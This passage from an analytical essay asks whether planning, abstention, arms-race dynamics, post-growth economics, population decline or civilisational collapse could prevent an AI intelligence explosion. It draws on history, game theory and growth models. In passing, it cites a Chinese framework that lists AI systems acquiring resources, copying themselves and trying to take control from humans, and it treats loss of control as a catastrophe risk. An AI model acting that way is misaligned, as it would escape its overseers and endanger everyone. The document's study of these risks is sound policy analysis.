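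None of these documents sets an intelligence explosion as a goal. They mostly propose using AI in factories, hospitals and government offices, and China could reach 90 percent adoption without any AI system improving another. But a government that wants AI to transform scientific research has no obvious reason to exclude research on AI. The 2025 guidelines do ask officials to assess the risk to jobs and to steer innovation towards fields that create work. A planned economy can do this more easily than a market one, but it would protect clerks and drivers long before a few thousand AI researchers.

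China's restrictions mostly concern what AI tells the public. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, generative AI services must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites people to overthrow the state. Companies whose services could influence public opinion have to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. But the rules exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in China, so a laboratory that automated its own research would fall outside them.

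Chinese officials have also considered that AI might threaten whoever is in charge. In 2024 a national standards committee published an *AI Safety Governance Framework* that listed the risk of AI systems acquiring resources, copying themselves and trying to take control from humans. The framework is voluntary, and the government's later plans still aim for faster adoption. At present, the government restricts AI that might weaken the Party's control over information and promotes AI that might strengthen the state, as the model predicts for a ruler who doesn't yet believe that AI could unseat him.

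The Soviet and Chinese cases both suggest that planning changes who holds the incentive to automate more than it removes it. Planning can greatly weaken the incentive among managers and ministries, which can cause real delay, but top leaders still have it, along with military motives that don't depend on markets. In a planned economy, a small number of people could decide to stop, whereas a market economy has to restrain thousands of firms that each gain from automation. A dictator may be able to make that decision alone, but a successor can reverse it just as easily.

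## Whether one society can abstain while others compete

A ruler who stops AI research at home has no control over research abroad. According to premise 4, countries that continue will eventually displace those that stop, either by taking them over or by forcing them to copy their rivals. If this is true, no country can abstain for long.

### How competition selects technology

The political scientist Allan Dafoe worked out the theory behind premise 4 in a 2015 article on technological determinism, the view that technology develops along its own path and shapes society. Most scholars use the term only to dismiss the view. They prefer to study how particular people made particular decisions, and they find many dead ends and rival designs. The bicycle, for example, could have looked different.

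Dafoe accepts this but thinks close-up studies can't explain patterns that last for centuries. In a February 2025 interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he mentioned that archaeologists find simpler societies the deeper they dig. He also pointed to farming, which spread across most of the world even though it seems to have made the typical person less healthy. Its spread would be hard to explain if history were simply the sum of what people wanted.

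His explanation is military and economic competition. Groups try out technologies for many reasons, and occasionally one makes a group richer or stronger. That group can then take land, trade or people from the others unless they adopt the technology too. After many rounds, most of the surviving societies use effective technology, although nobody set out to produce this result. Dafoe says that technology only opens a door, and "it's military economic competition that forces us through". The Mechanize essay's comparison to a stream running downhill relies on much the same reasoning.

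A small advantage is enough. If one society's economy grows a percentage point faster than its neighbour's, its size relative to the neighbour's multiplies by about 2.7 in a century and about 20 in three centuries.

Dafoe limits this claim to certain conditions, the most important of which is scale. A village can do without an effective technology for ten years, but a continent is unlikely to do without it for five hundred. Competition also has to be strong enough to harm the losers, and the technology has to add to military or economic strength. Differences in music, which adds to neither, can last indefinitely. A society that abstains therefore needs something to shield it from competition, such as distance, a protector or an agreement with its rivals.

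Some critics object that talking about AGI as inevitable takes away people's freedom to imagine alternatives. Dafoe replies that people who want to change history need to know where change will meet resistance, so that they can direct their effort where its effects will last. He now works for Google DeepMind, which is trying to build AGI, but he developed the theory as an academic. His reply is reasonable, and it also means that the theory can't be used as a general excuse, because it predicts pressure only where its conditions hold.

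### Japan's retreat from the gun

The best-known story about a society that gave up an effective weapon comes from Japan. According to the traditional account, Portuguese travellers brought matchlock guns to a Japanese island in 1543. By the 1590s, gunners made up about 30 percent of Japanese armies. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth, claimed that the Japanese stopped using guns after 1637 and went back to the sword for more than two hundred years. He thought this proved that people can control technology.

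In *a giant step back* (Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, 1979), a reviewer doubted that an oddity from a closed, feudal country at peace could prove so much. Japanese historians have since raised a more basic objection, that the Japanese never gave up their guns. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) sets out their evidence. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers owned more than 1,000 guns and the warriors only 200. The 955 households on Shiiba mountain had 436 guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. Villagers used them to hunt and to protect their crops from boar and deer. After a great uprising in 1637–38, one lord confiscated 324 guns from the survivors, but his successor gave them back.

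But Perrin was right that Japanese gun-making declined. The Tokugawa shogunate, the military government that ruled Japan from 1603 to 1867, required gunsmiths to get permission for their orders. It paid the gunsmiths of Nagahama a stipend whether or not they made any guns, so that they would not make unauthorised ones for money. Alexander Astroth, who has studied the decline, argues that the shogunate deliberately ended the manufacture and improvement of firearms, and that peace alone would not have done so (quoted in the blog post *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, lupusyonderboy, 2021). His argument is compatible with the historians' figures, because a well-kept matchlock lasts for generations.

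The Japanese kept the guns they had and largely stopped developing better ones. This history is a more useful comparison than Perrin's version, because a society that wanted to avoid an intelligence explosion could also keep its existing machines and stop improving them.

The shogunate could safely do this because it had almost no competition. It had defeated its last major domestic enemies by 1615, and in the 1630s it cut most of the country's ties with the outside world. For about two centuries no foreign power seriously tried to make it reverse this policy. In 1853, Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy arrived with four warships, two of them steam-powered, and demanded that Japan open its ports. He came back the following year with a larger fleet, and the shogunate signed a treaty.

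Competition then resumed inside Japan as well. The domains of Satsuma and Chōshū fought Western navies in 1863 and 1864, did badly, and bought modern weapons. In 1868 they led the overthrow of the shogunate. The new government built a Western-style army and brought in Western industry. Foreigners never conquered Japan, but they ended its policy, which is one of the two outcomes Dafoe's theory predicts.

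Guns were only a small part of Japan's disadvantage. It also lacked steamships, railways and modern iron foundries, so better muskets would probably not have kept Perry away. The example supports the claim that a society that falls far behind has to catch up or submit. It also shows that a society can abstain for a long time when its rivals are far away.

How well distance protects a society depends on its rivals' technology. The Pacific protected Japan from the Americans until they had steamships and a reason to cross it. The shogunate could control neither, and its isolation became less secure as foreign ships improved. Distance would protect a country even less from AI systems, because software can cross an ocean in under a second.

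### The Amish and Erewhon

The Amish are Christian communities, mostly in the United States. Each congregation of a few dozen families decides which technologies to allow, mainly by considering how they would affect family and community life. Most congregations let members ride in cars but not own them. Many Amish workshops run their tools on compressed air instead of grid electricity.

The Amish have grown from around 5,000 people in 1900 to more than 400,000 today, although a crude reading of premise 4 implies that they should have disappeared. They have large families, and most of their children stay. They compete economically and allow themselves enough technology to make a living. But they are pacifists, and they rely on the American government to defend them. Congress also exempted many of them from the national pension scheme in 1965, and in 1972 the Supreme Court let them take their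 children out of school after eighth grade, at about fourteen. The United States can protect and exempt the Amish because several hundred million other Americans go to high school, pay for pensions and staff the army.

A country could abstain from machine intelligence in the same way, under the protection of an ally that had it. Such a country might be pleasant to live in, and it would be an exception to premise 4. But it would not avoid an intelligence explosion, because the ally would have had one. The arrangement would also last only as long as the ally, or whoever controlled the ally's machines, chose to continue it.

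The Amish show that selection doesn't always favour the society with the most technology. Their population doubles about every twenty years. If that continued for two centuries, there would be around 400 million of them, more than the present population of the United States, and they would have to provide their own soldiers and police. Expensive land and children leaving the community would probably slow their growth before then. Even if it didn't slow, they would need centuries to outnumber competing societies, which may need only a few more decades to build self-improving AI.

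Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country that abstains without a protector. About four hundred years before the narrator arrives, a professor argues in a treatise that machines are evolving much faster than animals and will one day rule over people. The opponents of machinery win a civil war that kills half the population. They then destroy every machine that has been in use for less than 271 years and ban further inventions.

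The treatise contains an early version of premise 4. Its author argues that people suffer if they neglect machines or use inferior ones and prosper if they help improve them, so everyone has a reason to hasten their own enslavement. He still concludes that they must break with the machines. The Erewhonians can do this because mountains hide their country from the rest of the world. After escaping to England, the narrator tries to raise money for a company that would ship the Erewhonians to Queensland to work on sugar plantations.

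Butler was writing satire, which is not evidence about how real societies behave. But in the story the Erewhonians are safe only because nobody has found them, and satellites have since made it impossible to hide a country. A state that wants to abstain today has to consider how its rivals will react.

### A race between two states

Japan had some time to catch up after Perry arrived. A country whose rival was having an intelligence explosion might have only months, so it would have to decide in advance whether to compete, based on a guess about what its rival would do. Game theory studies decisions like this.

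Suppose two states each choose whether to race to build superintelligence or to hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1. Whatever the other does, a state gets 1 more by racing than by holding back, so both race and each gets 1 instead of 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the situation that premise 4 assumes.

Now suppose that whenever anybody races, there is a chance p of a catastrophe that leaves both states at −10. A lone racer gets 4 if things go well and −10 if they don't, which is worth

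4(1 − p) − 10p = 4 − 14p

on average. The other results change in the same way.

| State's choice | Rival's choice | No danger | Danger p | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Holds back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Race | Holds back | 4 | 4 − 14p | 1.2 |
| Hold back | Races | 0 | −10p | −2 |
| Race | Races | 1 | 1 − 11p | −1.2 |

Racing is still the better reply to a rival that races, unless catastrophe is certain. It yields 1 − 11p, which is 1 − p more than the −10p from holding back. The rival has already created the danger, and in this game a second racer doesn't add to it. But the best reply to a rival that holds back now depends on p. Racing alone is better than mutual restraint only if 4 − 14p is more than 3, so p must be below 1/14, or about 7 percent. Above that value, neither state gains by abandoning mutual restraint, so it is stable. Mutual racing is stable too, and which outcome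 occurs depends on what each state expects the other to do.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the real situation is this second kind, which they call a trust dilemma. They start from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and states are well informed and care most about survival. The same assumptions make racing very dangerous. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack first. A system that could defeat every army would also be a deadly threat if its owner lost control of it, and control would be hardest if the system's abilities grew fast enough to create such a military lead. Even if the owner kept control, a few people would have enough power to overthrow their own government.

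War and loss of control both count towards p. A 4 percent chance of war and a separate 4 percent chance of losing control add up to nearly 8 percent, which is over the threshold. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war. Concentration of power is different because it harms the country but may benefit the people who decide whether to race, so a dictator might count it in favour of racing, while a president who cares about democracy would count it against.

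Trust doesn't have to be complete. If p is 20 percent, holding back pays more on average as long as a state thinks there is at least a 31 percent chance that its rival will hold back too. In general the required chance is

(1 − p)/(13p)

which is 69 percent if p is 10 percent and only about 8 percent if p is 50 percent. Katzke and Futerman make the same point about inspections, which need not be perfect if racing is dangerous enough. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, similarly argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

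A state that fears superintelligence may still build it if it doesn't trust its rivals to hold back. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and thinks there is a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it stops, there is a 20 percent chance that China will go ahead, which it considers as bad as losing control. If the United States puts survival first, it therefore accepts the 10 percent risk and builds. If it thought the chance of China going ahead was only 5 percent, it would stop.

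Tokugawa Japan had a restraint of this type, even though guns were widespread. Enomoto describes an informal agreement that lords and villagers would not shoot at each other. In the mid-eighteenth century the shogunate, Japan's central government, generally forbade lords to use guns against rebellious villagers unless the villagers also used them. But the shogunate could punish either side, and nobody has that power over the United States and China.

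The conclusion also depends on the values assigned to each outcome. If a lone racer gained 10 instead of 4, racing alone would be worthwhile until p reached 35 percent. If the catastrophe were worth −100, it would stop being worthwhile at about 1 percent. People who disagree about racing often disagree about these values, and nobody can measure them.

States may also disagree about p, and one optimistic state is enough to start a race. Suppose five states could each build superintelligence, the true danger is well above the threshold, and each state independently has a 20 percent chance of wrongly judging it to be below. There is then a 67 percent chance that at least one state makes this mistake. If the others notice and can't stop it, their best response is to race too.

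The game also assumes that holding back is a single decision, which may not be true. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI because it would need enormous data centres. But AI companies are already automating their own research for ordinary commercial reasons. A government could believe it was holding back while its companies continued this work.

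### When rivalry creates the danger

In the game above, p is the same however many states race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a danger that comes from the race itself. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its level of safety, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the winner's level of safety, and if the AI is not safe, there is a disaster.

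A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if another team succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. The teams don't mind who wins when e is 0, but a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. Suppose μ is 1, so that dropping all precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest capability to the highest. If none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of 1/(en), or complete safety if that is 1 or more. Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The chances of disaster are as follows.

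| Teams and enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More hostility between rivals makes a disaster more likely in all of these cases. More rivals usually do too, but extra teams can reduce the danger when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. A team that doesn't know its position in the race is more cautious than one that knows it is slightly behind, or slightly ahead of a rival who is catching up. Governments that publish their progress to build trust could therefore make a race more dangerous if that trust doesn't develop.

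The model doesn't directly cover abstaining, because these teams can't choose to stay out. But a team with no rivals would take every precaution, and the danger would be zero. Suppose that in the game between two states, a lone racer is also perfectly safe, while two racers have a 50 percent chance of catastrophe. A lone racer then gets 4, which is better than the 3 from mutual restraint, so mutual restraint is no longer stable. Mutual racing is not stable either, because a state that joins a race can expect −4.5, while one that stays out gets 0. The stable outcome is that one state races and the other stays out.

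In this version, premise 4 is false as a claim about what every state must do, because one state does better by abstaining, but an intelligence explosion still happens. The catastrophe risk that Katzke and Futerman describe protects against this outcome only if a lone racer faces it too. They believe it does, since a state with no rivals could still be attacked or lose control, though it could take its time.

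### Technologies that destroy their adopters

If superintelligence ruined every society that built it, only those that abstained would remain, so the competition Dafoe describes should favour caution. In the game, holding back would be the better reply to a racer if a catastrophe hit only the states that raced and p was above 1/11, or about 9 percent.

The objection is correct about technologies that harm only their users, but superintelligence may not be one of them. Katzke and Futerman assume that losing control of it would endanger all of humanity, in which case no society would survive to benefit from abstaining.

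Selection also acts on the results a technology has had so far. Imagine that a technology lets a country overwhelm its neighbours after thirty years, but carries a 1 percent chance each year of destroying the country. The country has a probability of 0.99^30, or about 74 percent, of surviving long enough to absorb or convert its neighbours, and if disaster strikes after that, everybody is already using the technology. Farming, a milder example, seems to have been bad for the health of most early farmers, but they became numerous enough to push hunter-gatherers off the best land.

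Competition could still eliminate a dangerous technology over many trials, if some societies adopted it and visibly failed while others watched from a safe distance. But there may be only one trial of superintelligence, and even if it destroyed only the society that ran it, the intelligence explosion would already have happened. Societies can prevent the first explosion only by foreseeing the danger, though selection might prevent a second.

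A smaller accident could provide some of that foresight. Suppose two states are racing because each thinks p is 2 percent, and then an AI system causes a disaster that persuades both that p is 20 percent. Mutual restraint is now stable, and both would prefer it. But they are already racing, and at 20 percent each would stop only if it thought there was at least a 31 percent chance that the other would stop too. The accident may not give them any reason to trust each other, so they might keep racing unless they could also negotiate an agreement that each could verify.

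## Economies that do not grow, by choice or by decline

States race to build AI partly for economic growth, and a growing economy can pay for more research every year. A society whose economy stopped growing might therefore put less effort into AI and never reach an intelligence explosion. Many environmentalists and some economists want rich countries to stop growing for reasons unrelated to AI. A shrinking world population could also end growth without anybody choosing it.

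### What a steady-state economy holds constant

In the best-known definition, from the economist Herman Daly's *The Economics of the Steady State* (1974), a steady-state economy has a constant population and a constant stock of physical wealth, such as houses and machines. Births equal deaths, and factories only replace what wears out. Daly called the flow of materials and energy from the mine to the rubbish heap "throughput". Maintaining the stock uses up these materials and energy, so he wanted throughput to be as low as possible.

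Daly says outright that a steady state does not imply static technology. Progress continues, but it consists of getting more service from each unit of throughput:

service/throughput = (service/stock) × (stock/throughput)

A car that lasts twice as long improves the second ratio, because it halves the throughput needed to keep one car on the road. Better software improves the first ratio, because a fixed stock of chips does twice as much work when its software becomes twice as efficient. The software loop described earlier, in which AI systems improve AI on fixed hardware, therefore fits Daly's definition. A steady-state economy could have an intelligence explosion without building extra chips.

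The institutions Daly proposed also would not restrict research. The government would auction quotas for extracting resources, people would trade licences to have children, and the law would limit incomes and wealth. Higher resource prices would encourage inventions that use fewer resources. Daly also ruled out permanent decline in *From a Failed-Growth Economy to a Steady-State Economy* (2010), where he called a steady state incompatible with continuous growth, whether positive or negative.

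*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) uses "post-growth" as a broader term for several visions of the economy that reject rising GDP as a goal for wealthy countries and aim at wellbeing within environmental limits. These include Daly's steady state and degrowth, which calls for a smaller economy. Post-growth writers want societies to be selective about technology, and they deny that technological change is inevitable. But a country that chooses its technologies can still do a lot of research, for example by making fewer cars and hiring more scientists.

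### Pueyo's thought experiment

The ecologist Salvador Pueyo was early to connect degrowth with superintelligence. In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2018), he imagined superintelligence appearing in a neoliberal economy, where governments support markets but otherwise don't intervene in them. He assumed that engineers had already learned how to make AI pursue the goals they give it, so anything that goes wrong in his scenario results from the economic system.

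Firms expand largely by reinvesting the earnings they keep. In simplified form, Pueyo's equation is

retained earnings = output − wages − payments to owners and lenders − wear and tear − taxes

Economic selection favours the firms that retain the most earnings, so over time it reduces everything firms pay to people, even if nobody intends this.

Workers lose out first, as machines replace them or their wages fall to the minimum they need to live and work. Pueyo doesn't assume that human labour disappears, because machines need scarce minerals while human bodies consist of common elements. People might stay cheaper than machines in jobs that require little strength or intelligence. Senior managers would not have this advantage, since AI would make better decisions than they do.

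Pueyo expects owners to be the last people pushed out of the economy. Every dividend leaves a firm with less to reinvest, so firms with no effective owners, or owned only by other firms, would outgrow firms that pay dividends to people. If two firms start at the same size and earn 10 percent a year on their capital, and one reinvests everything while the other pays out half, the first is about ten times as large after fifty years. Firms would end up producing mainly for one another, and the economy could keep growing without benefiting anybody. Pueyo compares the remaining shareholders to parasites. Parasites in nature survive by reproducing in huge numbers, which shareholders can't do.

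Pueyo's argument about owners is weaker than his argument about workers. Firms can also grow with money from investors, as AI companies do now, and investors want something in return, so a firm that promises dividends may outgrow one that relies on its own earnings. Owners can also vote to replace the management or lobby for a change in the law. Pueyo's scenario assumes that most political limits on markets are gone, so it describes where selection would lead without them. The pressure on workers and managers requires much weaker assumptions, because any firm that wants to cut costs has a reason to replace them.

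Pueyo finds some hope in the owners' fate because rich people can't shield themselves from it as they can from pollution and poverty, which gives them a selfish reason to support a different system. He proposes degrowth with democratic control of markets, including international ones, so that economic selection rewards firms that serve people well. One method is Christian Felber's "common good balance sheet", which scores firms on their social and environmental performance so that customers and governments can favour the best ones. Pueyo suggests it could also score how dangerous a firm's software is.

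His reforms could delay an intelligence explosion and perhaps make it safer, but he doesn't say that they would prevent one. They "could moderate the pace of technological change", he writes, by relaxing the competitive pressure to innovate, and they should also lead people to build less threatening types of AI. He expects that deciding democratically how far AI should go would still be hard, and he warns that reform might become impossible well before superintelligence arrives.

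### Caps, tools and non-profits

O'Neill and colleagues argue that AI built in an economy whose goal is endless growth will probably pursue growth too, at people's expense. They propose limiting the resources that AI uses, governing it as a global commons, and favoring tools that people control over agents that act by themselves. They would also take AI development away from for-profit companies.

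Limits on resources could do the most to prevent an intelligence explosion, although O'Neill and colleagues suggest them mainly for environmental reasons. Governments could cap the energy that data centres use or set "compute budgets". An energy cap would restrict computation less each year as chips became more efficient. According to data that O'Neill and colleagues collected, the energy efficiency of leading AI chips doubled about every 23 months between 2016 and 2024. If this continued for twenty years, the same electricity would power about 1,500 times as much computation.

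A budget measured in calculations would not have this problem. Whether it would stop the software loop depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. If AI research requires ever larger experiments, a fixed budget could hold back progress for as long as governments enforced it. If AI researchers can make do with small experiments and r is above 1, their progress could accelerate within the budget.

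The preference for tools draws on a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others for a "scientist AI", which would explain the world without acting in it. People would still have to decide what to do with its explanations, which would limit the pace of research. But O'Neill and colleagues hope that such a system would accelerate science, which includes AI research. A short program that carries out the system's suggestions and returns the results could also turn it into an agent. A preference for tools would therefore not be enough, and somebody would have to enforce a rule against agents.

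Removing the profit motive would weaken premise 3, but firms and laboratories have other motives. OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit that intended to build AGI. O'Neill and colleagues also consider an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre. Such a laboratory might end the race between companies, but its purpose would be to develop AI.

They don't claim that a post-growth economy would avoid an intelligence explosion either. They write that "AGI is coming" and that its risks would probably be much lower in a post-growth economy. They also suggest that AGI could help such an economy work by finding efficient ways to meet people's needs and giving citizens a range of plans to vote on.

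### Three paths for research effort

The idea production function shows how much an end to growth could delay technology. For the economy as a whole, Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, takes β to be about 3 when λ is 1, based on the work of Bloom and colleagues. Ideas therefore get harder to find much faster than in chip design, where β was only about 0.2. With these values the function becomes

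g = θ·S·A^(−3)

Suppose technology now grows at 1 percent a year, and set today's technology A and research effort S both to 1, so that θ is 0.01. The simplest way to solve the equation is to follow the cube of A. When A grows at the rate g, A³ grows at 3g, so the amount added to A³ each year is

3g·A³ = 3θ·S = 0.03·S

A is the level of technology, set to 1 today. Each year of research at today's level adds 0.03 to A³, however advanced technology already is. Doubling technology means raising A³ from 1 to 8, and a tenfold increase means raising it to 1,000.

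**Effort keeps growing.** Technology can keep growing at 1 percent a year if research effort grows at 3 percent, since long-run growth is λn/β. Technology then doubles in about 70 years (ln 2/0.01) and rises tenfold in about 230 (ln 10/0.01). But a tenfold rise requires 1,000 times as much research effort, which human researchers could hardly supply. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) similarly derives a limit on economic growth from how fast people can reproduce.

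**Effort stays constant.** After t years,

A³ = 1 + 0.03t

Technology doubles after 7/0.03, or about 233 years, and rises tenfold after 999/0.03, or 33,300 years. It still passes any fixed level eventually.

**If effort shrinks by 1 percent a year**, the amount added to A³ shrinks at the same rate, so the additions total 0.03/0.01, or 3. A³ starts at 1 and therefore never exceeds 4, which limits technology to the cube root of 4, about 1.59 times today's level.

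| Research effort | Technology doubles | Technology rises tenfold | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 3% a year | after 70 years | after 230 years | No limit |
| Constant | after 233 years | after 33,300 years | No limit |
| Shrinks 1% a year | Never | Never | 1.59 times today's |

A steady-state economy that kept the same share of its people in research would follow the second path. It could delay a distant technology for longer than cities have existed, but would still reach it eventually. Only the third path has a ceiling, at 59 percent above today's level of technology, and it would prevent an intelligence explosion only if AGI requires more than that.

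These figures describe technology as a whole, including farming and house-building, and AI software improves far faster. In the data that O'Neill and colleagues collected, the size of the smallest model that could reach a fixed score on a common test of knowledge halved about every three months. That trend is based on only five models, but nobody disputes that AI improves faster than the rest of the economy.

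Because of this difference, the same decline in research that nearly ends progress in the wider economy would leave AI with plenty of room to improve. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that r is 1. If λ and β are both 1, a year of research at today's level adds about 1.1 (ln 3) to software efficiency, which starts at 1. If research effort shrank by 1 percent a year from today, all future additions would total 1.1/0.01, or 110. Software could still become 111 times as efficient, and it would improve tenfold in under nine years, even without AI helping with the research.

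### A shrinking population

Jones studied the third path because people in rich countries now have too few children to replace themselves. Growth models usually assume that the population is constant or growing. When he assumed that it falls by 1 percent a year, living standards levelled off at 60 to 90 percent above today's, depending on the values of λ and β. Even if ideas did not get harder to find, living standards would level off at about 2.7 times today's. Jones calls this the "Empty Planet" result, because knowledge stagnates while the population gradually disappears.

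The world's population is still growing. According to dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*, a German news agency report from July 2026, about 8.3 billion people are alive, and women have about 2.2 children on average. The United Nations expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Populations have already peaked in 63 countries and territories, including China, Japan and Russia.

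Other researchers expect the world population to peak earlier. The Russian news site APN reports in *Рождаемость в мире впервые упала ниже уровня воспроизводства населения* that the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and the doctoral student Patrick Norrick think world fertility is probably already below the replacement level. If current trends continue, they expect the population to peak at about 9 billion in 2056.

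A population decline of 1 percent a year is plausible after that. PLN-Pskov's *Рождаемость в мире впервые опустилась ниже уровня воспроизводства населения* gives the study's fertility figures for Brazil (1.52 children per woman) and Mexico (1.51). If women everywhere had about 1.5 children and generations were thirty years apart, each generation would be roughly 70 percent as large as the last, and the population would eventually fall by a little over 1 percent a year.

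Research effort need not fall as the population shrinks, because only a small part of the population does research. Suppose one worker in a hundred is a researcher and the workforce shrinks by 1 percent a year. A society could keep its research effort constant by raising the share of researchers by about 1 percent a year, and that share would take 230 years to reach one in ten. Technology would have nearly doubled by then. If research effort then began to shrink, the ceiling on technology would be about 2.2 times today's level instead of 1.59 times.

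*From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) also reaches a more optimistic result than Jones. In its model, productivity and output can outpace a declining population if research has a strong enough effect on productivity. This would be good for living standards, but outpacing a shrinking population is easier than reaching every possible level of technology.

To avoid an intelligence explosion, the decline also has to be permanent, and Jones's model shows why it might be. In the model, a society can return to growth by encouraging people to have more children, but only if it acts before technological growth falls to about 0.1 percent a year. After that, there is already so much knowledge per person that the ideas additional children would produce are worth almost nothing. Even a planner who wanted the best for each generation would then let the population shrink.

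But a population can't shrink by 1 percent a year forever. At that rate, 8.3 billion people would die out in about 2,300 years, and the decline would have avoided an intelligence explosion only through extinction. If the decline stopped earlier, research effort would be constant again and the ceiling would disappear. For example, if the population and research effort fell to one-hundredth of today's level over about 460 years and then stayed there, technology would reach twice today's level roughly 13,400 years later.

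The decline would probably stop, because some groups continue to have large families. Jones mentions ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel, who had more than seven children per woman, and the Amish are another example. If such groups keep having large families while the rest of the population shrinks, they eventually make up most of the population, which then starts growing again. This isn't certain, because children can leave the group or choose smaller families. But a permanent decline requires every group in the world to stay below replacement fertility.

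### Whether decline could come before automation

The available forecasts place the automation of research before either projected peak in population. O'Neill and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which computer scientists gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. They also cite the forecasting site Metaculus, where the median forecast for the first general AI system was 2032 as of April 2026.

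Such forecasts could easily be wrong by decades, but a declining population would also take decades to have much effect. If research effort shrank by 1 percent a year, it would still be at 74 percent of its peak after thirty years. Decline would therefore come first only if AI stalled before it could do AI research and stayed stalled for most of this century. This could happen if present methods reach their limits and nobody finds better ones. But AI companies already report that their systems do part of their AI research.

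A shrinking workforce also gives employers more reason to automate, as the response of automation patents to wages suggests. In the dpa-AFX report, Frank Swiaczny of Germany's Federal Institute for Population Research says automation and AI could partly make up for the shortage of workers. A government worried about paying pensions is unlikely to forbid automation that could fund them. Jones says his results are not a forecast, and he names AI as one way growth could continue while the population falls.

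### Forgetting, collapse and recovery

The calculations so far assume that people never forget anything. Jones mentions the case of Tasmania, where a small, isolated population lost technologies over thousands of years. Forgetting would give even constant research effort a ceiling. Suppose a society loses 0.1 percent of its technology every year. With λ equal to 1 and β equal to 3, technology stops rising when new ideas only replace the lost ones:

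0.01·A^(−3) = 0.001

A³ is then 10, and technology levels off at about 2.15 times today's level. A steady-state economy that kept its knowledge poorly could therefore avoid distant technologies permanently. But modern societies store knowledge in so many copies that gradual forgetting seems unlikely, and Jones thinks storage may remain effective even as the population declines. A worldwide collapse could destroy far more knowledge at once.

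If people rebuilt afterwards, a single collapse would only delay an intelligence explosion. Bostrom points out that every collapse in history has been local, and that other societies carried on where the fallen ones stopped. He finds it hard to think of a plausible worldwide collapse that people would survive without ever being able to rebuild civilisation. To avoid an intelligence explosion this way, civilisation would have to collapse again and again, each time before it automated AI research.

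Bostrom thinks such a cycle would eventually break, because it's hard for the same cause to bring down every advanced civilisation without ever killing everyone. Nuclear war, for example, might destroy several civilisations in a row, but the next one might prevent it by disarming, or have a war that nobody survives.

Explanations of past collapses face the same difficulty. The anthropologist Joseph Tainter blames the rising costs of bureaucracy, armies and other kinds of complexity, but a society can sometimes scale these back. The geographer Jared Diamond emphasises damage to forests, soil and water, which a society can learn to manage. An endless cycle of collapse and recovery would need what Bostrom calls a "carefully calibrated homeostatic mechanism". Like a thermostat, it would have to push civilisation down whenever it became too advanced and back up whenever it fell too low.

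Repeated collapse would prevent an intelligence explosion only if every civilisation fell before it automated AI research. Ours may already be close to automating it, so a later civilisation might only have to get slightly further, and it could study whatever books and machines survived from ours. Even a small chance of success in each cycle of growth and collapse would add up over many cycles.

Resource depletion is perhaps the best candidate for a lasting cause. Daly notes that people use the richest ores first, so extracting the same amount of metal takes more and more energy and equipment. Each civilisation might leave less for the next and so reach a lower peak. But this would be a gradual descent into permanent poverty rather than a cycle, and it may not happen. Pueyo points out that people can recover minerals scattered in the environment if they have enough energy, and much of the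 metal in a ruined city would be easier to reach than ore. Sunlight, wind and rivers would still provide power, although without cheap coal and oil a second industrial revolution might take much longer than the first.

Bostrom describes three ways for the cycle to end. People could die out, become "posthuman", or build a civilisation that no longer collapses. Becoming posthuman might well involve machine intelligence. A civilisation that no longer collapses would have the time and knowledge to build self-improving AI, so it would avoid an intelligence explosion only if it decided not to and kept to that decision.

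## Dangerous technologies that the world has held back

Whether a civilisation could decide not to build self-improving AI depends partly on whether people have ever refused a technology they could build. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy called such refusal "relinquishment" and considered it the only realistic protection against the most dangerous technologies. The usual examples are human cloning, gene-edited babies, biological weapons and nuclear weapons, all of which governments have restricted.

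Avoiding an intelligence explosion would require stricter restraint than any of these. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by the research group AI Impacts, explains why. Someone who worries about nuclear waste probably thinks two power plants are about twice as bad as one, but a single AI system could endanger the whole world. A single violation might therefore defeat a ban on self-improving AI, whereas a ban on cloning would still mostly succeed.

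### Human cloning

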